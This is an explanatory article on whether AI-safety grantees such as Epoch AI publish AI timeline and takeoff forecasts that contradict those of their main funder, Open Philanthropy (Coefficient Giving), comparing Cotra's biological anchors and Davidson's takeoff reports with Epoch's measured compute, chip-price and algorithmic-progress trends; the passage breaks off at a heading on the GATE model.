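# AI safety grantees that publish forecasts contradicting their funder's

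## The funder's forecasts and the organizations it pays

Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Its staff have also published forecasts of when AI will transform the world economy (known as timelines) and how quickly AI will improve as it approaches and passes human ability (known as takeoff). Some of the organizations that depend on its grants study the same questions, and several have published forecasts that contradict the funder's, some predicting faster change and others slower. The main example is Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in machine learning.

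A grantee that disagrees has reasons to keep quiet. The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* (2022) put the funder's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it supplied most of the money in the field, so an organization that lost its support would have few other funders to turn to. Grants also run out, and the people who decide on the next one work with the people who wrote the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person to expect funding decisions to rest on roughly the views in its published reports, and to address those premises if MIRI wanted money.

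That is one critic's memory of a conversation, and people who knew the funder disputed that account. One of them replied under the post that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than the reports suggested. The same commenter pointed to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and wrote that without this belief the cause would not rank so high. The two sides disagree about which forecast guided the grants, but neither thinks forecasts were irrelevant.

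### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft of the biological anchors report in September 2020. The report is about transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her measure of that impact was economic growth ten times as fast as today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

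Cotra estimated when such software will exist by asking in what year some project could afford the computation to train it. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her 200-plus-page draft, goes through the steps.

Cotra's forecast starts with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a generally intelligent system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra based the estimate on how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence. Cotra assigned weights to several defensible answers, which span thirteen orders of magnitude.

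| What the requirement resembles | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
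| More than any of these | none | 10% |

For scale, GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective.

The three neural network rows carry 65% of the weight, and they come from a short multiplication:

computation = operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

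A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, about three or four words of easy text. Cotra assumed that the model would do as much computing in that time as a brain does in one second. The number of data points grows with the size of the model. Horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. It is about a second for guessing the next word, but it might be months for running a research project, because nobody can score the attempt until it is over. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to about 12 days, and the long one up to about 32 years. She called this range the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

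Cotra then extended three trends to estimate what a project can pay for. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs by row. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

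A rough calculation puts the medium horizon at 2044. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. After 24 years of falling prices, it would buy nearly 800 times as much, or 8 × 10¹⁹. Suppose the largest economy has reached $40 trillion by then. The 1% cap allows a training run of $400 billion, which buys about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra allowed for up to a thousandfold improvement in algorithms at this horizon, which makes the run equivalent to the required 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training runs would reach the short-horizon requirement sooner and the evolutionary one much later, if at all.

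Cotra's weighted average of all the rows gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2040 for her aggressive inputs and 2090 for her conservative ones, both of which she considered defensible.

Two years later, Cotra (2022) shortened her own timeline in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had assumed that a transformative model must do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since much better AI would soon follow and could automate the rest. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, which reduced the computation required. She had set the 2020 starting point for computation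 per dollar nearly ten times too low, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Her new probabilities for transformative AI were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that her median had moved ten years earlier.

In the update, Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory shift money toward AI risk, but that they would not for now because Open Philanthropy was limited by its capacity to find and judge grants. She also described the pressure on her own estimate. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most people, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have said they were too short. Anyone in her circle who wanted to please others would have erred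 toward early dates. A grantee arguing for later dates therefore disagreed with others in that circle as well as with the funder.

### The takeoff report

In Cotra's 2020 model, AI contributes nothing to AI research until transformative AI arrives, an odd feature that she acknowledged in 2022. Her colleague Tom Davidson built a model without that restriction and summarized the result in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

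Davidson kept Cotra's basic picture, in which more effective compute makes AI more capable. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. But he made the trends in hardware and algorithms depend on the effort that people, and later machines, put into research. AI that can do some useful work attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more research. AI also takes over part of the research. If it does 20% of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and Davidson estimated that progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.3. At 40%, the factor is about 1.8. Faster research produces more capable AI sooner, and that AI takes over a larger share of the research.

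Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by the wages people earned for it in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganization. The measure therefore concerns what AI can do. Davidson thought actual adoption, from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, would take about ten years if the AI was safe to use.

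The length of takeoff depends most on how much more effective compute AI needs to automate the last task than to automate the easiest fifth of tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew fivefold each year, closing that gap would take almost six years. Closing it in three would require more than twentyfold growth each year. Davidson expected annual growth during this period to be more than fivefold and thought it could reach a hundredfold. In his simulations, automating research shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

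Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, he gave a probability of about 10% to a takeoff shorter than three months, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. He warned that these probabilities were not robust. They depend heavily on how much computation full automation requires, which he estimated at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If it were 10³¹ instead, the chance of a takeoff under a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

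The main brake in the model is the work that AI cannot yet do. Economists describe such a situation with a production function of this form:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are two inputs, such as machines and cognitive labor, a is the weight of the first, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, the scarce input limits output. Astral Codex Ten, in a 2023 explanation of the report, gives Davidson's value of ρ as −0.5. At that value, with equal weights and both inputs starting at one unit, unlimited cognitive labor on a fixed stock of machines raises output only fourfold, about the limit that Davidson reports for GDP. A reader who thinks AI research needs chips and long experiments more than it needs ideas will choose a more negative ρ than Davidson's and get a slower takeoff.

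Davidson expected AI to far surpass human ability less than a year after full automation, because AI research would have so many more workers. He supposed that by then it would take about four million researcher-years to double the quality of AI software, a hundred times what it took when he wrote. But the chips that trained the system could also run some 100 million copies of it, which would finish the first doubling in about a month or less. His model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, nine years before the biological anchors report's median, which was 2052 before rounding.

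Epoch was involved from early on. Davidson thanks Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others there for writing the model's code and its interactive website. Davidson has since left the funder and sits on Epoch's board.

### Staff reports without an official forecast

Both documents came from individual employees. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to circulate her report's graphics widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect the organization's "institutional view." The funder also published doubts from its own side. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* announced that a critical review by David Roodman, dated April 2020, had been added to the public folder of reviews of Cotra's draft. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method but acknowledged most of the weaknesses that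 critics had named.

The reports also disagreed with each other. One participant in the 2025 debate recalled that only the biological anchors report had a median about thirty years away. An earlier report by Davidson, which estimated timelines from the track record of other ambitious research efforts, forecast much longer timelines, and his takeoff report forecast shorter ones. That participant still thought a thirty-year median was a fair summary of the organization's view around 2020. Another stressed that many people with different beliefs had worked there and concluded that "we can't really talk about what 'Open Phil believed' coherently."

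The funder's forecasts have also become less frequent. In February 2026, the latest figure Astral Codex Ten gave for Cotra was still 2040, from her 2022 update, though it guessed that her estimate had since moved earlier. Davidson continued his line of work after moving to Forethought, a research organization. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article whose title gives its conclusion, that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent it. That is a former employee's view, not the funder's. A grantee that wants to know what its funder thinks in 2026 has to rely on documents that are three to six years old.

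### Epoch AI's money

Epoch received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, two months before Cotra's update. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as an organization that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI, so the funder knew it was paying for work on a question it was also studying itself. The second grant is the clearest evidence of this, though only one grant was smaller. It gave Epoch $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI, the funder's term for research on large questions of this sort.

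Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants up to October 2026.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
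| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Coefficient Giving's donations add up to $47,845,707, and nearly half of that came in the last one. The other donors with stated amounts gave a total of $2,211,000. The largest were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000 in two grants, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000. Coefficient Giving therefore provided about 96% of the money from donations with stated amounts.

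The funder's share of Epoch's total income is lower, by an unknown amount, because the list leaves out donations under $70,000 and gives no figure for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Epoch also earns undisclosed sums from contracts with clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the investment firm Bridgewater and the British government. Still, Epoch would need a great deal of consulting work to replace a funder of this size, and it writes that it relies primarily on donors.

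Despite this dependence, Epoch asks potential partners whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" before it agrees to work with them. It explains that it wants to be able to state what it believes to be true, whoever paid for the research. It also undertakes to disclose industry sponsorship, and makes no policy recommendations. Editorial independence protects a finished text from a funder who wants changes, but it can do little about a researcher who drops an awkward project before anyone has objected, or a funder who quietly declines to renew a grant. The only available evidence of either is what Epoch and other grantees went on to publish and whether the money kept coming.

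### How to grade a disagreement

To contradict a funder can mean quite different things, and some of them cost a grantee far more than others. There are four levels.

- Disagreement over an input: the grantee uses the funder's model but disputes a number that goes into it, such as the rate at which algorithms improve.
- Disagreement over the result: the grantee publishes a different date, or a different length of takeoff, by whatever route.
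- Disagreement over the method: the grantee denies that this sort of model can answer the question, for instance because the history of brains reveals nothing about what an AI needs.
- Disagreement over the work: the grantee's conclusion implies that the funder should not be paying for this work, or should pay for something else.

A single case can involve more than one level, and a dispute that looks modest can have large effects. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo admired the biological anchors report and thought every timeline should start from it. He then replaced the numbers he found wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and, as he recalled in the 2025 debate, got a median of about 2030. This disagreement over inputs moved the result by twenty years.

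The levels correspond more closely to the risk a grantee takes by disagreeing. A grantee who corrects an input helps the funder make a better forecast, and Epoch's measurements of computing growth are close to what its grants were for. The funder has also paid prizes for criticism of its views on AI. A grantee who argues that transformative AI is remote, or that the danger is small, disputes the reason Karnofsky gave in 2016 for ranking the cause so high. If any grantees keep quiet to protect their funding, that grantee should be the first to do so. Disagreement over the work is therefore the strongest evidence of independence, and disagreement over an input is the weakest.

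Some apparent contradictions disappear on inspection, and three checks catch most of them. One is whether both sides are forecasting the same milestone. Cotra's 2020 report was about software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, and Davidson's was about software that can do every cognitive task, whether or not anyone uses it. The gap between these milestones could be long. In the same debate, late in 2025, one commenter still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for Cotra's economic milestone and put their own at about 2045, while others were naming dates before 2030 for human-level AI.

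Whether a forecast contradicts the funder's also depends on when it was written. The published figure went from 2050 to 2040 in under two years, so a grantee's forecast of 2040 would have contradicted the funder's researcher in 2021 but matched her view in late 2022. Publication dates can mislead, though. An engineer who worked on the takeoff model recalled that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, more than a year before outsiders could read it.

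It also matters whether a forecast comes from an organization or from one of its employees. Cotra's draft did not commit Open Philanthropy to its conclusions, and by the same standard an essay by one Epoch employee does not commit Epoch, which says its staff hold diverse opinions. An organization that publishes a forecast under its own name risks its grant, while an employee who publishes one alone may risk much less, or may risk a job.

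## Epoch's measurements of computing growth against the funder's assumptions

Epoch AI helped build the takeoff model before its own data cast doubt on some of the model's inputs. Epoch's staff wrote the code, built the website and ran the simulations behind Davidson's report, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Visitors to the site can change the inputs to see how the forecast responds, compare scenarios side by side, read the equations and look through the results of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who later co-wrote Epoch's main study of algorithmic progress, gave Davidson feedback on the report.

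The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on it, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The first two multiplied give physical computation, the number of operations performed. Epoch has measured all of these, and most of its figures show faster growth than the funder's two reports assumed. Disagreement over inputs is the mildest kind, but growth rates compound, so a modest error in one becomes a very large error within a decade.

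### Training computation and spending

Epoch keeps a database of AI models with their publication dates and the number of operations used to train each one. For a language model, that number is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Epoch calculates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For leading language models since 2020, it estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Epoch's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, still shows fivefold growth.

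The funder's reports assumed much slower growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* restates Cotra's assumptions as spending and computation per dollar each doubling every two and a half years, which makes physical computation grow 1.75-fold a year. That is a little unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise faster in the early years. Following her projections, Davidson guessed that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion, compared with about $10 million for Google's PaLM, the largest publicly known run when he wrote. That is a 400-fold rise over eight years, or 2.1-fold a year, and better chips bring the growth of physical computation to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch's measured rate is still nearly twice that.

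Davidson noted that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, but he expected engineering obstacles to make further growth harder. His model allows for a surge after "wake up," his term for the point when investors and governments grasp how much money AI could make. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, he calculated that human investment would then raise effective compute about fivefold a year. Epoch found that physical computation alone grew fivefold a year from 2020 onward, before any gain from algorithms, so Davidson was right to expect a surge but expected it too late and underestimated its size.

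Epoch's dashboard shows the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year, against Davidson's guess of 2.1-fold. The dollar amounts for 2030 are closer than those rates suggest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that developing a single leading model will cost billions of dollars, which is compatible with Davidson's $4 billion. The training hardware would cost about $200 billion, but developers can use the same chips for many other jobs, so only a small part of that cost counts toward any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover each company as a whole, so they don't measure spending on training runs alone.

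Epoch and Davidson agree that the chip supply will eventually slow this growth. A training run can grow quickly while it uses a small share of the world's chips, but once that share is large, it can grow only as fast as the supply. Davidson thought a run could realistically use at most about 30% of the world's computing power for four months. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed AI capacity while it lasts, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. Epoch also projects that the largest run will grow 1,000-fold by 2030. Unless developers train for longer, that run would need about 39% of all capacity, more than Davidson's maximum. In May 2026, Epoch warned that growth could slow for this reason within a few years, once the top developers hold a much larger share of the world's chips.

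### Chip prices

Epoch's early data on chips matched the funder's assumption. Davidson used Epoch's data on graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models, to estimate how much chips improve with a given amount of research. Between 2006 and 2022, computation per dollar grew at 28% a year, continuously compounded, which means it doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra had assumed. Cumulative spending on chip research grew 5.4% a year over the same period, so each doubling of research had brought 28 ÷ 5.4 = 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. Davidson used 5.2 as his central estimate. Another data set, for 2008 to 2018, would have given him 4.3 and a forecast of slightly slower progress.

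Epoch's dashboard now gives a higher figure, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch calculated this from the average performance buyers got per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips each quarter. The measure barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Because so much of the rise came from one generation, three years of data are not enough to tell whether the long-run trend has changed.

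### Algorithms

The widest disagreement, relative to the funder's figure, is about algorithms. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every two and a half years, although most measurements already suggested one to two. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming about half that speed for general AI. Cotra reasoned that researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and would be less efficient at reducing the computation needed for something nobody had built. Davidson added that people may tend to measure the areas where progress is fastest. He estimated that assuming faster progress would bring his timelines forward by two to five years.

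Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured the rate for language models, which are much closer to general AI than image classifiers are. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size:

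L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other letters are constants. To account for better algorithms, the researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year. They compared about 90 versions of this formula and chose one that accurately predicted results they had held back.

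Since training computation is proportional to N × D, the two gains combine:

T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Better algorithms double the effective number of parameters in time T_N, the effective amount of data in time T_D, and effective compute in time T. If T_N and T_D were both 16.8 months, T would be 8.4 months. The study's estimate of T is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 1.3-fold growth that the funder's reports assumed. The estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

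Other measurements give similar results. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier found a halving time of nine months for image classifiers (interval 4 to 25 months). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares both figures with a rate based on the falling price of running openly available models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that rate is 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A rough direct check gave a median of about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, so it gives little information about the exact rate.

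*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea of a steady rate. It attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. The gain also depends on the size of the training run. Epoch's rate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold. On this account, the 8.4-month figure averages long periods of little progress with rare jumps, and extending it into the future assumes more such jumps. Ho and Besiroglu's team had tested formulas that allow for this kind of change, and some fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

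However, the objection does not justify the funder's slower figure. Davidson himself had noted that some new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, and said this was one reason the compute needed for general AI might be falling faster than the compute needed for image classification.

| Growth per year | Funder's assumption | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 2.1-fold to 2030 | 3.5-fold |
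| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold for 2006–2022, 1.5-fold since 2023 |
| Physical training computation | about 2.8-fold | 5-fold (4 to 6) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |

### The takeoff model with Epoch's numbers

In early 2025, an analyst put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and posted the results on an online forum. With its original settings, the interactive version projected that AI would be able to do every task in the economy by about 2040. The analyst's central scenario moved that date to 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one to 2026 and a conservative one to 2035, for an average of about 2030.

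Epoch's numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from the analyst's assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Because Davidson's model ties the share of tasks AI can do to effective compute, this assumption cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The assumption alone moved the date to 2032, and combining it with Epoch's numbers moved the date to late 2028. The analyst considered Epoch's growth rates uncontroversial and the 2.5% figure more debatable.

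Using Epoch's numbers, the analyst calculated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The 12-fold figure is four- to fivefold growth in physical computation multiplied by roughly threefold growth in efficiency. Over five years, 12-fold growth compounds to about 250,000-fold and 2.5-fold growth to about 100-fold. Davidson assumed a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all. Developers would close that gap in less than four years at the faster rate and in about ten at the slower one.

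The two rates cover slightly different things, though. Epoch's figure for physical computation includes the gain from better chips, while the settings the analyst lists for the original model cover only spending and algorithms, which multiply to about 2.5. Davidson expected computation per dollar to double roughly every three years. Including that gain would raise the original rate to about 3.1-fold a year, or 300-fold over five years. The 2.5 also applies only before "wake up." If Davidson's fivefold annual growth after that point lasted five years, it would compound to about 3,000-fold.

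Epoch's estimates are also uncertain. The low ends of its intervals, fourfold a year for computation and 1.8-fold for algorithms, combine to give 7.2-fold growth a year, or about 19,000-fold over five years. Even that total is about six times Davidson's.

None of this requires 12-fold growth to last. In the analyst's central scenario, growth in both computation and algorithms slows from 2025 because training runs would otherwise become too expensive. Epoch's projection of a 1,000-fold increase in physical computation by 2030 is equivalent to five years of fourfold annual growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that fivefold annual growth would make the increase about 3,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure is easy to confuse with the 12-fold growth,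 but it measures the price of using AI and doesn't belong in this calculation.

The analyst also had to decide why algorithms were improving so fast. Davidson had estimated that each doubling of research effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The analyst kept that number and assumed that research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, which produces threefold annual progress. But Besiroglu's data on paper authorship, which Davidson used in his report, show effort growing by only 20% to 42% a year, depending on the field. At the 36% Besiroglu found for language research, Epoch's measured progress would imply nearly three doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. That is more than twice Davidson's central estimate, though within the range of 0.8 to 5 that he simulated. The choice between faster growth in effort and higher returns to it matters most for what happens after AI takes over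 the research, because higher returns make runaway progress more likely.

### Correction or dissent

Epoch did not publish the 2030 date. Epoch argues in *AI in 2030* that trends in computation cannot show when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, since nobody knows how much more computation that will take. Cotra tried to estimate that amount in the biological anchors report. Epoch therefore disagrees with the funder about method as well as inputs, although it does not attack Cotra's report.

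"Dissent" is too strong a word for Epoch's findings on growth rates, because Open Philanthropy was paying Epoch to study such trends and Davidson was helping people correct his numbers. He gave feedback on the 2024 language model study, which found much faster progress than he had assumed. He also discussed the re-run of his model at length with the analyst and made suggestions.

It is less clear whether the funder adopted the corrections. Davidson used Epoch's chip data and Besiroglu's researcher counts from the start. He knew that measured progress in algorithms was faster than he assumed, but he kept the slower rate when estimating how soon AI would reach human level, with software doubling every two and a half years. When estimating how quickly AI would then go far beyond human level, he wrote that software was already doubling roughly once a year. The slower rate therefore delayed the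 forecast arrival of human-level AI without slowing the progress forecast after it. Davidson's help with the 2025 re-run shows that he took Epoch's later figures seriously, but it did not commit Open Philanthropy to them.

Epoch continued to receive grants after it published its study of language models in March 2024. It received $4,132,488, and a larger grant followed. Epoch's own list dates the smaller grant to April 2024, but *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates it to February 2025.

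Epoch's correction is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates disagreement, because it helped the funder's case and gave nobody there a reason to spend less on AI safety. If computation and algorithms improve faster than Cotra's and Davidson's published reports assumed, transformative AI is likely to come sooner, which strengthens Karnofsky's 2016 reason for ranking AI risk so high. Epoch's measurements also supported the view, which people kept putting to Cotra, that her timelines were too long.

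## Epoch's case against a takeoff driven by automated AI research

Epoch's measurements changed the numbers in Davidson's takeoff report but not its mechanism. He expected progress to accelerate largely because AI would do a growing share of AI research. Two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disputed this in early 2025 in an issue of Epoch's newsletter, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They predicted that AI would transform the economy by doing ordinary jobs on a huge scale, and that research would never be the main way it did so.

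Erdil and Barnett were responding to CEOs Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. But the view they disputed is close to the one Davidson had built into a model for Open Philanthropy.

### What research adds to growth

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to do all research and development would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, even if it were used for nothing else. But they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

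Epoch's evidence comes from US statistics. Output per hour worked grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded R&D. A 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens implies a similar amount for public R&D, so private and public R&D together explain about 0.4 points, or 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment per worker. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

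Spending fits this pattern. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in equipment, buildings and other capital, and $1 trillion in private R&D. It spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. In the US economy, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times Erdil and Barnett's estimate for 1% more R&D. Even if research caused all productivity growth, as some economists assume, 1% more R&D would raise output by only about 0.3%.

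These figures are good evidence about where AI will make money, especially since a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit. They are weaker evidence against the takeoff report. In Davidson's model, AI research matters because it produces better AI, which can then do everything else, so research itself need not produce most of AI's economic value. R&D's share of past growth is also weak evidence about what would happen if one small field suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers.

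### Automating a whole research job

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will master research before ordinary office work, because they think research takes more than abstract reasoning. A US government survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of these, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and got similar results.

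They concluded from this that an AI able to do a researcher's entire job would need to operate software, coordinate with colleagues, manage long projects and handle physical equipment. An AI with those abilities could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of automation, visible to everyone, before AI can take over research.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research, though, since AI researchers do most of their work on computers. One critic, replying on an online forum, gave several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. Failed attempts matter less in their work, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. The work is also lightly regulated, and the companies building AI know the job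 well and have records of how their own staff do it.

The critic also thought economic value was the wrong measure. Even if ordinary automation adds more to growth, automating research on AI, chips and weapons could do more to shift power between countries.

Another gap in the argument is that AI can speed up research well before it can do the entire job, as it does in Davidson's model. So even if the breadth of a researcher's job delays full automation for years, research could still accelerate substantially before then.

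### Thought without more experiments

Erdil and Barnett challenge the takeoff report most directly on the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. Epoch had earlier estimated that this was about as likely as not if progress required only researchers' effort.

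In 2025, Erdil and Barnett called that condition "most likely incorrect." Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. They pointed out that software progress and computation for experiments were both growing three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in the other software fields they examined. This suggests that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that it does not show how far clever researchers could do without them.

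The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 0.7% more machines per worker, σ is 0.7. Oberfield and Raval estimated this value for American manufacturing in 2014, and Erdil and Barnett used it as an example. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of either input eventually limits output.

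The takeoff report's formula for bottlenecks applies to AI research if K is computation for experiments, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI do, and Y is the speed of software progress:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With σ at 0.7, ρ is about −0.43 and 1/ρ is about −2.33. Give experiments and thought equal weights, and keep K at 1. As L grows without limit, L^−0.43 shrinks to zero, which leaves:

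Y = 0.5^(−2.33) ≈ 5

If the number of chips stayed fixed, unlimited thought would therefore make progress about five times as fast. Ten times as much thought would make it 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would provide most of the possible gain, making it 3.7 times as fast.

Davidson assumed the equal weights when he later tried to reconstruct the argument. Erdil and Barnett wrote only that, at 0.7, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The limit depends heavily on the weights, and would be about 17-fold if experiments had a weight of 30%.

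A limit on speed is also different from a limit on total improvement. A company progressing at five times the normal speed could pass a tenfold improvement and keep going. Epoch's conclusion follows from the formula only if the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises quickly enough to stop the process.

Erdil and Barnett's second reason to expect bottlenecks was that software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. They described all this evidence as low in quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more for AI research. They concluded only that a software-only singularity is unlikely.

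### The GATE model

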